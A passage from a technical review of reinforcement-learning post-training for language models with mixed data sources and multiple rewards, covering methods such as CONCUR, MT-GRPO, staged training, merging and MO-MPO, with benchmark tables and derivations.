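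For math, where the main reward is 0 or 1, the length scores become zero if every answer in the group is correct, and the group has no effect on the update. If some answers are wrong, the result is the correctness score alone, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. Length therefore never makes one correct answer score higher than another.

The default version, CONCUR-T, always applies both conditions. An adaptive version, CONCUR-A, drops the condition at the maximum for an auxiliary reward that has tended to agree with the main one among passing responses. It never drops the condition for math, because correctness gives all passing responses the same score, so agreement among them can't be measured.

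### Results on three models

Leng and colleagues trained each model for 300 steps with 512 prompts per step and tested it on 15 benchmarks. They also ran GDPO with all auxiliary reward weights set to zero.

| Model | Method | Math | Code | Instruction following | Writing | Average of 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GDPO | 41.3 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| | GDPO without auxiliaries | 49.2 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
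| | CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
| | CONCUR-A | 49.5 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GDPO | 46.6 | 61.6 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| | GDPO without auxiliaries | 55.5 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| | CONCUR-T | 56.4 | 63.2 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| | CONCUR-A | 55.9 | 60.8 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 63.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | GDPO | 50.2 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 53.9 |
| | GDPO without auxiliaries | 59.4 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 49.9 | 57.8 |
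| | CONCUR-T | 56.5 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 |
| | CONCUR-A | 58.3 | 60.2 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 59.4 |

With every model, both versions of CONCUR averaged more than four points above GDPO. Six of the 15 benchmarks are math tests, so the average favors methods that do well on math. When the four tasks are weighted equally, CONCUR-T still leads GDPO by 3.6 to 5.0 points. The six other methods in the comparison, including MT-GRPO, which reweights whole tasks, all averaged within three points of GDPO.

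Dropping the auxiliary rewards gave most of the gain on math but lowered the writing scores by 4.6 to 8.7 points. CONCUR-T beat this simpler option by 1.3 to 3.5 points on average, although on OLMo-3 the model trained without auxiliary rewards was better at both math and code. Dropping them may work just as well for a run that is mostly math and code.

Further runs tested the two conditions separately. Applying only the order condition raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO but changed math scores little. Adding the condition at the maximum then raised math scores by at least 6.6 points. Halving the weights of the auxiliary rewards helped math much less, because length still determines the order when all the answers are correct, even if its weight is small. On each base model, PAPO, a method that ranks passing responses by the auxiliary rewards, had the lowest math score of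 all the trained models in the main comparison.

Math's share of the update fell as its scores rose. Over the last 20 steps, the share was at least 24% on every model under GDPO and at most 18% under CONCUR-T, which removes the influence of groups in which every answer is correct. Part of math's share under GDPO came from ranking correct answers by length, so a large update share does not necessarily mean the model is learning the task.

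The GDPO figures also provide a rough check on the component-count derivation. Math has two of the ten components in the mixture, so counting components predicts a share of 20%, but the measured shares were 24% to 28%. Correlation probably explains some of the difference. A wrong math answer always gets a length score of zero, so correctness and length had a cosine similarity of 0.89 on the 4-billion-parameter model. The sum of two normalized components correlated at 0.89 has a variance of 3.8, which is more than the variance of the sum of three uncorrelated ones. The check is rough because the run drops groups whose responses get identical scores on every component, so the tasks may not contribute equal numbers of groups.

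The comparison favors CONCUR in one respect. The length reward is meant to keep answers short, but the math and code benchmarks measure only accuracy and allow responses of up to 32,768 tokens. While the 4-billion-parameter model was training, the average length score of correct math answers rose under GDPO and fell under CONCUR. Part of CONCUR's math gain may therefore come from allowing longer answers, which a developer who pays per token might not want. CONCUR's length scores still stayed higher than those in the run without auxiliaries.

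Leng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the auxiliary rewards only on training responses. They also tested only one mixture, with length rewards and a single reward-model score as auxiliaries. The writing gains over GDPO were smaller when a second judge graded the responses, falling to 0.9 points for CONCUR-T on OLMo-3. A judge also supplies the main reward for writing, so CONCUR makes the auxiliary rewards follow that judge's scores, including any errors.

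The order condition may be wrong for some tasks. Even a tiny difference in the main reward takes priority over the auxiliary rewards, so a response that scores 0.81 on a noisy rubric can't get a lower auxiliary score than one that scores 0.80. CONCUR also needs the main reward for every response it reorders. A math problem with no reference answer has no correctness order to restore, so length or style would still determine the whole update.

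## How one data source comes to dominate training

The update share adds up squared advantages, so it reflects how many prompts a source has and how large their advantages are. It doesn't account for response length or how strongly each token's gradient moves the model, so a source can dominate a run even when the advantages look balanced.

### Five factors

Let $g_s$ be the part of the batch gradient that comes from source $s$. Ignoring clipping, its length is

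$$\lVert g_s \rVert = \frac{G}{Z}\; n_s \, f_s \, a_s \, L_s \, h_s.$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of prompts sampled from the source, $f_s$ is the share of their groups in which rewards differ, and $a_s$ is the mean absolute advantage in those groups. $L_s$ is the average response length in tokens, weighted by absolute advantage. The group size $G$ and the loss's divisor $Z$ are the same for all sources. The remaining factor, $h_s$, is the norm of the source's gradient per token and per unit of advantage. It is small if individual tokens have small gradients, or if their gradients point in different directions and cancel.

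The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical batch.

| Factor | Math | Chat | Math relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Groups whose rewards differ | 40% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute advantage in them | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| Tokens per response | 4,000 | 500 | 8 |
| Gradient per token (arbitrary unit) | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Product | | | 1.2 |

Under GRPO, every group with differing rewards has the same sum of squared advantages. Math has 20 such groups and chat has 50, so math's share of the update by this measure is 29%. But math's gradient is 1.2 times as long as chat's.

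The length factor depends on how the loss is normalized. If the loss is divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, long responses count for more. The original GRPO loss divides each response's loss by the response's length, which removes $L_s$. Math's gradient would then be only 0.15 times as large as chat's, if the gradient per token stayed the same. In practice, length rarely has its full effect because token gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, so $h_s$ tends to be lower for longer responses.

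The factor most likely to change during a run is $f_s$. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ right-or-wrong scores contains both kinds is

$$f = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If a model answers a math prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight responses has differing rewards is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 57% at $p = 0.9$ and 34% at $p = 0.95$. A judge's scores for chat nearly always differ at least slightly, so chat groups keep their gradient. Suppose a run drops groups with equal rewards and refills the batch from the same mixture, half math and half chat. As the model improves from 50% to 90% and then 95% on every math prompt, math falls from half of the batch to 36% and then 25%. Larger groups slow this decline, since with 16 responses, 81% of math groups still have differing rewards at $p = 0.9$.

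Missing score components can also help one data source dominate training. A group of responses loses its gradient once they all score the same on the remaining components, which happens sooner when a prompt has fewer components.

### How to log each factor

| Factor | What to record for each source |
|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | Number of prompts, including those drawn to refill the batch |
| Groups whose rewards differ | Share of groups with a nonzero standard deviation, before any filter removes the others |
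| Advantage size | Mean absolute advantage in those groups, after all standardizing and masking |
| Response length | Tokens per response that enter the loss |
| Gradient per token | Length of the source's gradient, divided by the product of the other factors |

The first four need only numbers the training code already has. Recording which component differs within a group also helps, since differences in length alone can keep a group of correct math answers in the update.

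The gradient requires a separate backward pass for each source, and the obvious way to measure it is biased. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, explain why. If $\hat g$ is the average gradient of $B$ independent samples and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of a single sample's gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat g \rVert^2\big] = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma).$$

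The second term is pure noise, and it is large because a language model has so many parameters. It makes small sources look more powerful than they are. If the true squared length is 1 and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is 200, a source with 100 samples in the batch appears to have a squared length of 3, and one with 20 samples appears to have 11.

Wu and colleagues remove the bias by splitting the samples into two halves, computing a gradient for each, and taking the inner product $\langle \hat g_1, \hat g_2 \rangle$. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the product equals $\lVert g \rVert^2$ on average. In a GRPO run, the halves should contain different prompts, because responses to the same prompt share a baseline. A single estimate can be negative, so the log should show a moving average.

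The study measured gradients only in the network's last attention block to save computation. For one model, it also checked the first and middle blocks, where the gradients were noisier but the same tasks had the largest ones.

### Large gradients without large gains

Wu and colleagues used this method on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. They trained each model with GRPO on two mixtures, sampling all tasks in a mixture equally often. One mixture combined programming, MATH problems, financial questions about tables (FinQA), and Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. The other contained only math problems, at three levels of difficulty.

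On the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as for MATH. In the second mixture, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the harder problems, which means the gradient itself was up to 5.7 times as long. All these tasks used the same reward (1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, 0 otherwise), so reward scale can't explain the gaps.

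Wu and colleagues found that larger gradients did not correspond to larger gains, measured as the rise in a task's average training reward around a given step. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture but among the smallest gains. Arithmetic still had the largest gradients in the second half of training, when it was improving least.

They also tested whether sampling more often from the tasks with large gradients would help. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

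| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, by gradient | Math tasks, equal sampling | Math tasks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Sampling by gradient size lowered the average in five of six cases. Several of the differences are small, but the results support Wu and colleagues' limited claim that gradient size is a poor guide to where training helps.

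None of the usual statistics explained the imbalance. Gradients grew with the mean absolute advantage within a task, but tasks with the same advantage had very different gradients, with MATH's much smaller than FinQA's. Prompt length didn't explain the imbalance, since arithmetic had the shortest prompts in its mixture and FinQA had the longest in the other. Response length showed no clear pattern. Most of the imbalance therefore seems to come from $h_s$, which none of the easily logged statistics measure.

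A result from optimization theory shows why gradient size can be informative within a task but misleading between tasks. For a sufficiently well-behaved loss $f$ with minimum $f^*$,

$$2\mu \le \frac{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}{f - f^*} \le 2\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ describe how sharply the loss curves. The squared gradient of a single task thus roughly tracks how much is left to learn. Two tasks can have different values of $\mu$ and $\beta$, so the one with the larger gradient may have less left to learn. (The loss of a language model does not strictly meet the conditions, so this is an analogy more than a proof.)

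Wu and colleagues argue that the imbalance harms the tasks with small gradients and call for methods that correct it. Their experiments support this argument only indirectly, because they made the imbalance worse and never tried reducing it. A developer who finds that one source has a much larger gradient should check whether the other sources are still improving before changing anything.

### Changing the reward on half of the data

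Yin and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the reward on one data source affects another. They trained on a mix of math and chat in two runs. In one, a single reward model scored both halves, and in the other, a verifier scored the math half. They also trained on math alone and on chat alone. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier instruction training, and used 60 batches of 1,024 responses, one per prompt.

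| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math only, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math only, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mixed, reward model for both halves | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier for the math half | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

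The verifier seems to raise the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lower the AlpacaEval score by 7.5, but the math gain is doubtful. When Yin and colleagues repeated the single-reward-model run with another random seed, it scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME. The two seeds average 79.6 on MATH500 and 13.7 on AIME, close to the verifier's result. The AlpacaEval loss is better supported, since the second seed scored 52.5 there, but it still depends on one judge model. A second judge graded only three runs, none of them mixed.

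The loss may have occurred because training on the math half no longer reinforced the qualities that the reward model scores highly, or because the chat half lost influence. The team divided the reward-model scores by 20 only in runs that combined them with a verifier, and they report no other divisor, so the type of reward and its scale changed together. If the scores had the within-prompt standard deviation of 4 assumed earlier, dividing by 20 would leave chat with 14% of the update.

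A separate run on chat prompts alone offers a rough check. It used about 3,000 prompts and trained on about 30,700 chat responses, the same number as the chat half of each mixed run. It scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval, nearly identical to the mixed run with the verifier. This suggests that the chat half kept most of its effect despite the division, and that the mixed run with one reward model scored higher because it applied that model to the math half as well. But the chat-only run made half as many updates, and single runs can match by chance. Repeating the mixed run with divisors such as 5 and 80 would settle the question.

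Another mixed run replaced the competition problems with questions from the web, mostly in science and engineering, and used a small verifier model to score the answers. A third of the way through training, this run scored only 46.3% on the coding benchmark HumanEval, where the other runs had reached at least 79%. It caught up by the end, with 81.1% on HumanEval and 43.6 on AlpacaEval. Logging each source's advantages might have explained the dip.

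Yin and colleagues also applied the two rewards in sequence, starting the second stage from the model that the first had produced.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Math, verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
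| Chat, reward model | Web questions, verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training in sequence avoids having to choose a divisor, because the two rewards never share a batch. Training on math and then chat gave the highest MATH500 score of any run, but each stage had a full budget of 5,000 prompts, so these models trained for twice as long as the mixed ones. No mixed run of the same length exists for comparison.

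The effect of training order varied, and the last source used did not always dominate. Adding a math stage after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while adding a stage of web questions hardly changed it. Chat training raised the score to 61.2 when it started from the base model, but only to about 50 when it followed a verifier stage.

### Giving weak tasks more weight

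Instead of fixing the mixture in advance, a run can adjust it while the model trains. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, propose a method, MT-GRPO, that samples more prompts from tasks with low rewards or slow progress. Each task $k$ has a score $s_k$ and a sampling weight $z_k$, which the code updates after every step:

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k, \qquad \xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta z_k (s_k - \bar s), \qquad z = \mathrm{softmax}(\xi).$$

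Here $J_k$ is the task's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the last step, and $\bar s$ is the weighted average of the scores. A task that scores below $\bar s$ gains weight. A large $\lambda$ favors the task with the lowest reward, while a small $\lambda$ favors tasks that are improving slowly.

Older methods for protecting weak groups raise the weight of groups with a high loss. That fails with GRPO because GRPO's objective can be zero both when all the answers are right and when they are all wrong. Ramesh and colleagues therefore set the weights using the reward instead of the loss. They added an improvement term because a version based only on reward moved almost all the weight to whichever task was currently worst and left the others with almost none for long periods.

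The mix of tasks in a batch depends on both the task weights and how many of each task's groups are uninformative because all their rewards are equal. Suppose two tasks each have a weight of 50%, but rewards differ in 20% of the first task's groups and 80% of the second's. If the code drops the uninformative groups and refills the batch, only 20% of the batch comes from the first task. MT-GRPO's sampler instead sets a target for the number of informative groups from each task and keeps sampling until it meets the targets or reaches a limit. To reduce the number of sampling rounds, it draws more prompts from tasks likely to lose many groups. In this example, it would draw 80% of its prompts from the first task. It would then sample about 3.1 prompts for each one kept, compared with 2 for ordinary refilling.

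Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of puzzles with checkable answers: Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, in which the model infers a rule from examples. Using a 3-billion-parameter model, they compared the method with GRPO and with DAPO, which drops groups whose rewards are all equal and refills the batch.

| Mixture | Result for the worst task |
|---|---|
| Three or nine puzzle tasks, 3-billion-parameter model | 16 to 28 points above GRPO, about 6 above DAPO |
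| MATH, ARC and science questions, 7-billion-parameter model | 12.6 points above DAPO |

In the second mixture, MT-GRPO reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO. On the nine tasks, raising $\lambda$ improved the worst task but lowered the average. With a small $\lambda$, MT-GRPO did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Because MT-GRPO redistributes training effort, a developer who cares only about the average may gain nothing from it.

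The method also did less well on a broader mixture of math, code, instruction following and writing. Leng and colleagues used it there as a baseline for CONCUR, their method for keeping minor rewards in line with the main one. The averages over their 15 benchmarks were as follows.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 | 54.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 58.4 | 57.2 |
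| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.3 | 53.9 | 56.7 |

MT-GRPO scored below both GDPO and GRPO on the two Qwen models. GRPO is the closer comparison because MT-GRPO builds on it. On OLMo, MT-GRPO beat all six other existing methods, including those two. Math had the lowest benchmark scores of the four task groups under GDPO on every model. MT-GRPO's math average was 4.6 points higher than GDPO's on OLMo but about one point lower on each Qwen model. MT-GRPO also generated more responses per step than the other methods, so its OLMo result may partly reflect extra computation.

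The weighting rule probably suits this mixture less well. It treats a lower average reward as a sign of a weaker task, which is reasonable if every reward is the share of correct answers. But a model that averages 0.6 on a writing rubric and 0.6 on unit tests isn't necessarily equally good at both. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only checkable rewards.

Missing scores can also distort the task weights. In the running example, counting chat's missing correctness score as zero gives chat a lower average reward than math, although both have the same style scores. MT-GRPO would then shift weight to chat, whereas filling in 0.5 would remove the gap. The choice of constant can therefore change the training mixture through the task weights, even though it has no effect on GRPO advantages. A rule that sets weights from average rewards should average only the components that all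 sources share, or measure each source against its own starting level.

### Training on one source at a time

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids competition between domains within a batch by giving each domain its own training stage. NVIDIA trained its two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first on human preferences using a reward model, then on instruction following, math, programming and finally software engineering.

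The team trains each domain in a separate stage partly for speed. A rule can check a math answer much faster than a test server can run a program, so separate stages keep math batches from waiting for code to finish. They also let the team choose the learning rate, response length and other settings for each domain, and avoid the need to compare reward-model scores with test results within a stage.

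The whole sequence improved every domain in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | After all stages | Gain over the model before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 87.9 | 17.9 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 40.8 | 19.6 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 71.1 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 37.2 | 11.1 |

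These gains do not isolate the effect of training in stages, because a mixed run on the same data might have achieved them too.

In staged training, a source can dominate by coming last and erasing what the model learned earlier. Wang and colleagues report that later stages rarely lowered scores in earlier domains and sometimes raised them. Ramesh and colleagues saw more forgetting when they trained on their three puzzle families in turn, for 240 steps each. Their results also depended on the order. The best sequential run reached 41.1% on the worst of the nine tasks, compared with 46.3% for MT-GRPO. DAPO on the mixture scored about six points below MT-GRPO, so the best sequential run did about as well as ordinary mixing.

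The models' starting points may explain part of the disagreement. The Nemotron-Cascade models had already learned all the domains from large sets of example responses, so each stage refined existing skills. Ramesh and colleagues started from a base model that had to learn the puzzles during the run. In Yin and colleagues' runs, a math stage lowered the AlpacaEval score by nine points and a stage of web questions lowered it by less than one, which suggests that the similarity of the stages also matters.

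### Training specialists and combining them

A developer can also train a separate model on each source, all from the same starting model, and then combine the results. No source can then crowd out another during reinforcement learning, because the combining step determines the balance between them.

Merging combines the parameters directly. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\theta_s$ the specialist for source $s$, the merged model is

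$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_s \alpha_s (\theta_s - \theta_0).$$

The coefficients $\alpha_s$ now serve as source weights, and a developer can try many values without more training. A specialist that moved far from the starting model still has more influence than one that stayed close, unless its coefficient is smaller. The specialists' changes can also interfere with each other, since training did nothing to make them compatible.

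The alternative is distillation, which DeepSeek adopted in place of its mixed stage. In the on-policy version, the final model writes the responses and a specialist's token probabilities supply the training signal. Every source then has the same kind of signal for every token of every response. A chat prompt without a correctness score no longer needs special handling, although the specialist's own training may have had to handle such prompts. The sources can still differ in response length and gradient per token.

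*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines staged training with distillation. During the stages, the model learns from the best intermediate model for each domain. NVIDIA reports that this recovers benchmark performance lost as the training environments grow more complex, which suggests that stages alone did not fully prevent forgetting.

### Does behavior carry over between sources?

A missing style score on math matters mainly when the good style a model learns on chat prompts doesn't carry over to its math solutions.

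Skills can carry over between tasks. In *Audio-R1*, Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026) trained an audio model on three tasks whose answers are known from how the team built them. The tasks were to find clips identical to a given one, choose the segment that fills a gap in a recording, and put three segments in order. Each single-task run had as many training steps as the run with all three tasks. The table shows accuracy after training, in percent, averaged over three runs.

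| Training | Identical clips | Filling a gap | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 75.0 | 27.3 |
| Identical clips only | 95.7 | 84.7 | 32.5 |
| Filling a gap only | 87.0 | 94.1 | 35.7 |
| Ordering only | 82.3 | 88.3 | 53.2 |
| All three | 97.6 | 96.4 | 59.7 |

Training on any one task improved the other two, though the gain on identical clips from training on ordering is within the variation between runs. Training on all three was best throughout, so here the sources helped each other more than they competed. Jeong and colleagues show that skills transfer between tasks, but they did not test a reward component that only one source has, because all three tasks used the same two components, correctness and format.

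Yin and colleagues' runs come closer, because their chat training never scores correctness. Chat training alone raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 79.2, almost as much as training on math with a verifier did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics and statistics. An analysis of the wrong answers found fewer reasoning errors, so the gain did not come only from better formatting. The reward model may have contributed by giving higher scores to good reasoning.

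The evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from math to chat, is less convincing. Training on math with a verifier raised AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 29.9 and Arena-Hard from 26.5 to 64.2, but much of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer. The base model could barely hold a conversation, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran into the length limit, compared with 3% after math training.

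Starting from a model that already followed instructions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the transfer from math to chat nearly disappeared.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Math, verifier | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Chat training still improved math as much as math training did, although both gains are small.

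Some behavior that a model learns on one kind of task does not carry over to another. Chat training with the reward model lengthened the chat answers of Qwen3-4B-Base but did not noticeably lengthen its math solutions. The median AlpacaEval response grew from 668 to 729 tokens, while the median MATH500 response stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, close to the base model's 466.

These experiments change the prompts or the whole reward at once, so they can't show how far the effect of scoring a single component on one source carries over to another. To test this for style, a developer could train on the same mixture three times, scoring style on both sources, only on chat, and on neither, and then compare the style of the math solutions. Style learned on chat may not carry over to math, because the model can often distinguish the sources. For example, Yin and colleagues' math prompts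 all include an instruction to put the final answer in a box, so the model could learn one way of writing for those prompts and another for the rest. A behavior that matters everywhere, such as refusing dangerous requests, is therefore safer to score on every source.

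## Parallels in multi-objective and multi-task reinforcement learning

Researchers training agents for games and robots have long had to balance several rewards. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, one task has several rewards, such as one for speed and one for low energy use. In multi-task reinforcement learning, one agent learns several tasks, each with its own reward. A mixed language-model run combines the two, because a math response has several reward components and the math task also competes with the chat task.

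### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

In a multi-objective problem, each action earns a vector of rewards with one entry per objective. The value of a policy $\pi$ is also a vector, $\mathbf{V}^\pi$, which holds the expected total reward on each objective. If each response gets a single set of scores, $\mathbf{V}^\pi$ is the model's average score on each component.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Dominance often leaves two policies unranked, so choosing between them takes a scalarization function, which turns the vector into one number. The usual choice is linear:

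$$V_{\mathbf{w}}^\pi = \sum_k w_k V_k^\pi.$$

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a weight as how much one unit of an objective contributes to the total. In its mining example, the weights are the prices per kilo of different minerals. A price per kilo gives the wrong total if the quantities are in tons, and a reward weight is likewise wrong if its objective is measured in different units. The table compares two hypothetical models, with each objective weighted 0.5.

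| Model | Correctness | Style | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with correctness on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 4.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 3.40 |

Changing the unit of correctness switches the choice from B to A, although the models and the stated weights are the same. To keep the original choice, the developer would have to divide the weight of correctness by 10. The Pareto front doesn't depend on units, because dominance compares models on each objective separately.

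### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Some trade-offs are out of reach for any weights. Suppose a model can adopt one of three fixed behaviors, with the following average scores.

| Behavior | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

None of the three dominates another. But if the weights add up to 1, C always totals 0.4, while the better of A and B totals at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects C.

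This gap exists only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A stochastic policy could follow A half the time and B the other half, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and dominates C. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that with stochastic policies, weighted sums with positive weights can reach every Pareto optimal policy. A language model samples its responses, so it is a stochastic policy. But the proof assumes that every stochastic policy is available, and a network with limited capacity may not be able to represent every mixture.

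A mixture of A and B can maximize a weighted sum, but it is never the only option that does. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and any other weights select A or B alone. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same geometry for long-running problems. Some corner of the front always attains the best weighted sum, and every other point on the front is a mixture of corners.

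Tchebycheff scalarization gives more control. It minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value $V_k^*$ of each objective, apart from a small constant:

$$\min_\pi \max_k\; \lambda_k\,(V_k^* - V_k^\pi).$$

Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions that earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Equal preferences $\lambda_k$ give the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and preferences of 0.75 and 0.25 give (0.65, 0.35).

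Whether a mixture is worth having depends on who receives the responses. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the utility of average results from the average utility of single outcomes. The second matters to a patient, for example, who cares about the result of their own treatment. Suppose a response is only as useful as the lower of its two scores. If C scores 0.4 on both objectives every time, each response has a utility of 0.4. The mixture of A and B has better averages, but each of its responses scores zero on one objective and so has a utility of zero. A developer can train for C by taking the minimum of the two scores for each response before averaging. Bai and colleagues use a nonlinear reward with a similar purpose, capping the reward-model score when the rubric score is low.

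### MO-MPO: a separate improvement for each objective

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MO-MPO (multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimization), a method that doesn't depend on the rewards' units. It combines improved policies instead of adding the rewards together, in three steps that repeat throughout training.

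First, the agent learns a separate function $Q_k(s,a)$ for each objective $k$. This function estimates how much of that objective's reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Next, the method finds an improved policy $q_k$ for each objective on its own. This policy maximizes the expected $Q_k$ but can't move too far from the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, has to stay within a limit $\epsilon_k$ on average over the states. The solution is

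$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right),$$

where the method solves for the temperature $\eta_k$ that matches the limit.

Finally, the method fits a single new policy to all the improved ones by supervised learning:

$$\max_\theta \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim q_k}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

with another limit on how far the policy can move in one update.

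In MO-MPO, the developer expresses preferences through the limits $\epsilon_k$. If all rewards for one objective become 20 times larger, $Q_k$ and $\eta_k$ both grow by a factor of 20, so $q_k$ stays the same. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this in a problem with three actions and two objectives. Multiplying the first objective's rewards by 20 did not change the policies from MO-MPO. The weighted-sum version, however, then chose the first objective's best action even when that objective had a weight of 0.1 and the other had 0.9, since 20 × 0.1 is more than 0.9.

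The advantage also appeared in a harder task, where a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When the energy penalty was ten times larger, the weighted-sum version no longer learned to run well, but MO-MPO still did. In a task with three aligned objectives on similar scales, the two methods did about equally well. In a motion-tracking task, the weighted sum covered a somewhat wider range of trade-offs, although some of its policies neglected one objective.

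MO-MPO is closely related to GDPO. For small limits, the KL divergence is approximately the variance of $Q_k/\eta_k$ divided by 2, which gives

$$\eta_k \approx \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_a\, Q_k(s,a)\big].$$

The first gradient step then sums the objectives' advantages, each divided by $\sigma_k$ and multiplied by $\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$. This resembles GDPO with weights proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_k}$, so quadrupling the limit $\epsilon_k$ doubles that objective's influence. But $\sigma_k$ is an average over all states, like the root-mean-square divisor in source-level scaling, so when actions in one state score almost equally, their small advantages aren't scaled up to full size.

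### If MO-MPO lacked an objective on some data

All of the MO-MPO experiments had complete rewards, so its behavior with missing rewards is inferred here from the equations. Suppose the code gave every response to a chat prompt the same correctness value. Whatever that value was, the exponential factor would be the same for all responses, so the improved policy for correctness would equal the current policy on that prompt.

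The constant would still have two side effects. The limit $\epsilon_k$ applies to the average divergence over all prompts, so the scored prompts would receive all of the allowed divergence. If a quarter of the prompts had a correctness score, those prompts could diverge four times as much on average, which doubles the influence of correctness on them. On the other prompts, fitting the new policy to an unchanged copy of the old one would slow the learning of style. An implementation could avoid both effects by averaging the divergence only over scored prompts and leaving the correctness term out of the fit on the others.

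Alternatively, the learned function $Q_k$ could impute correctness for prompts without a score, but the policy would then learn to produce responses whose correctness $Q_k$ overestimates.

### How reward clipping changes the goal

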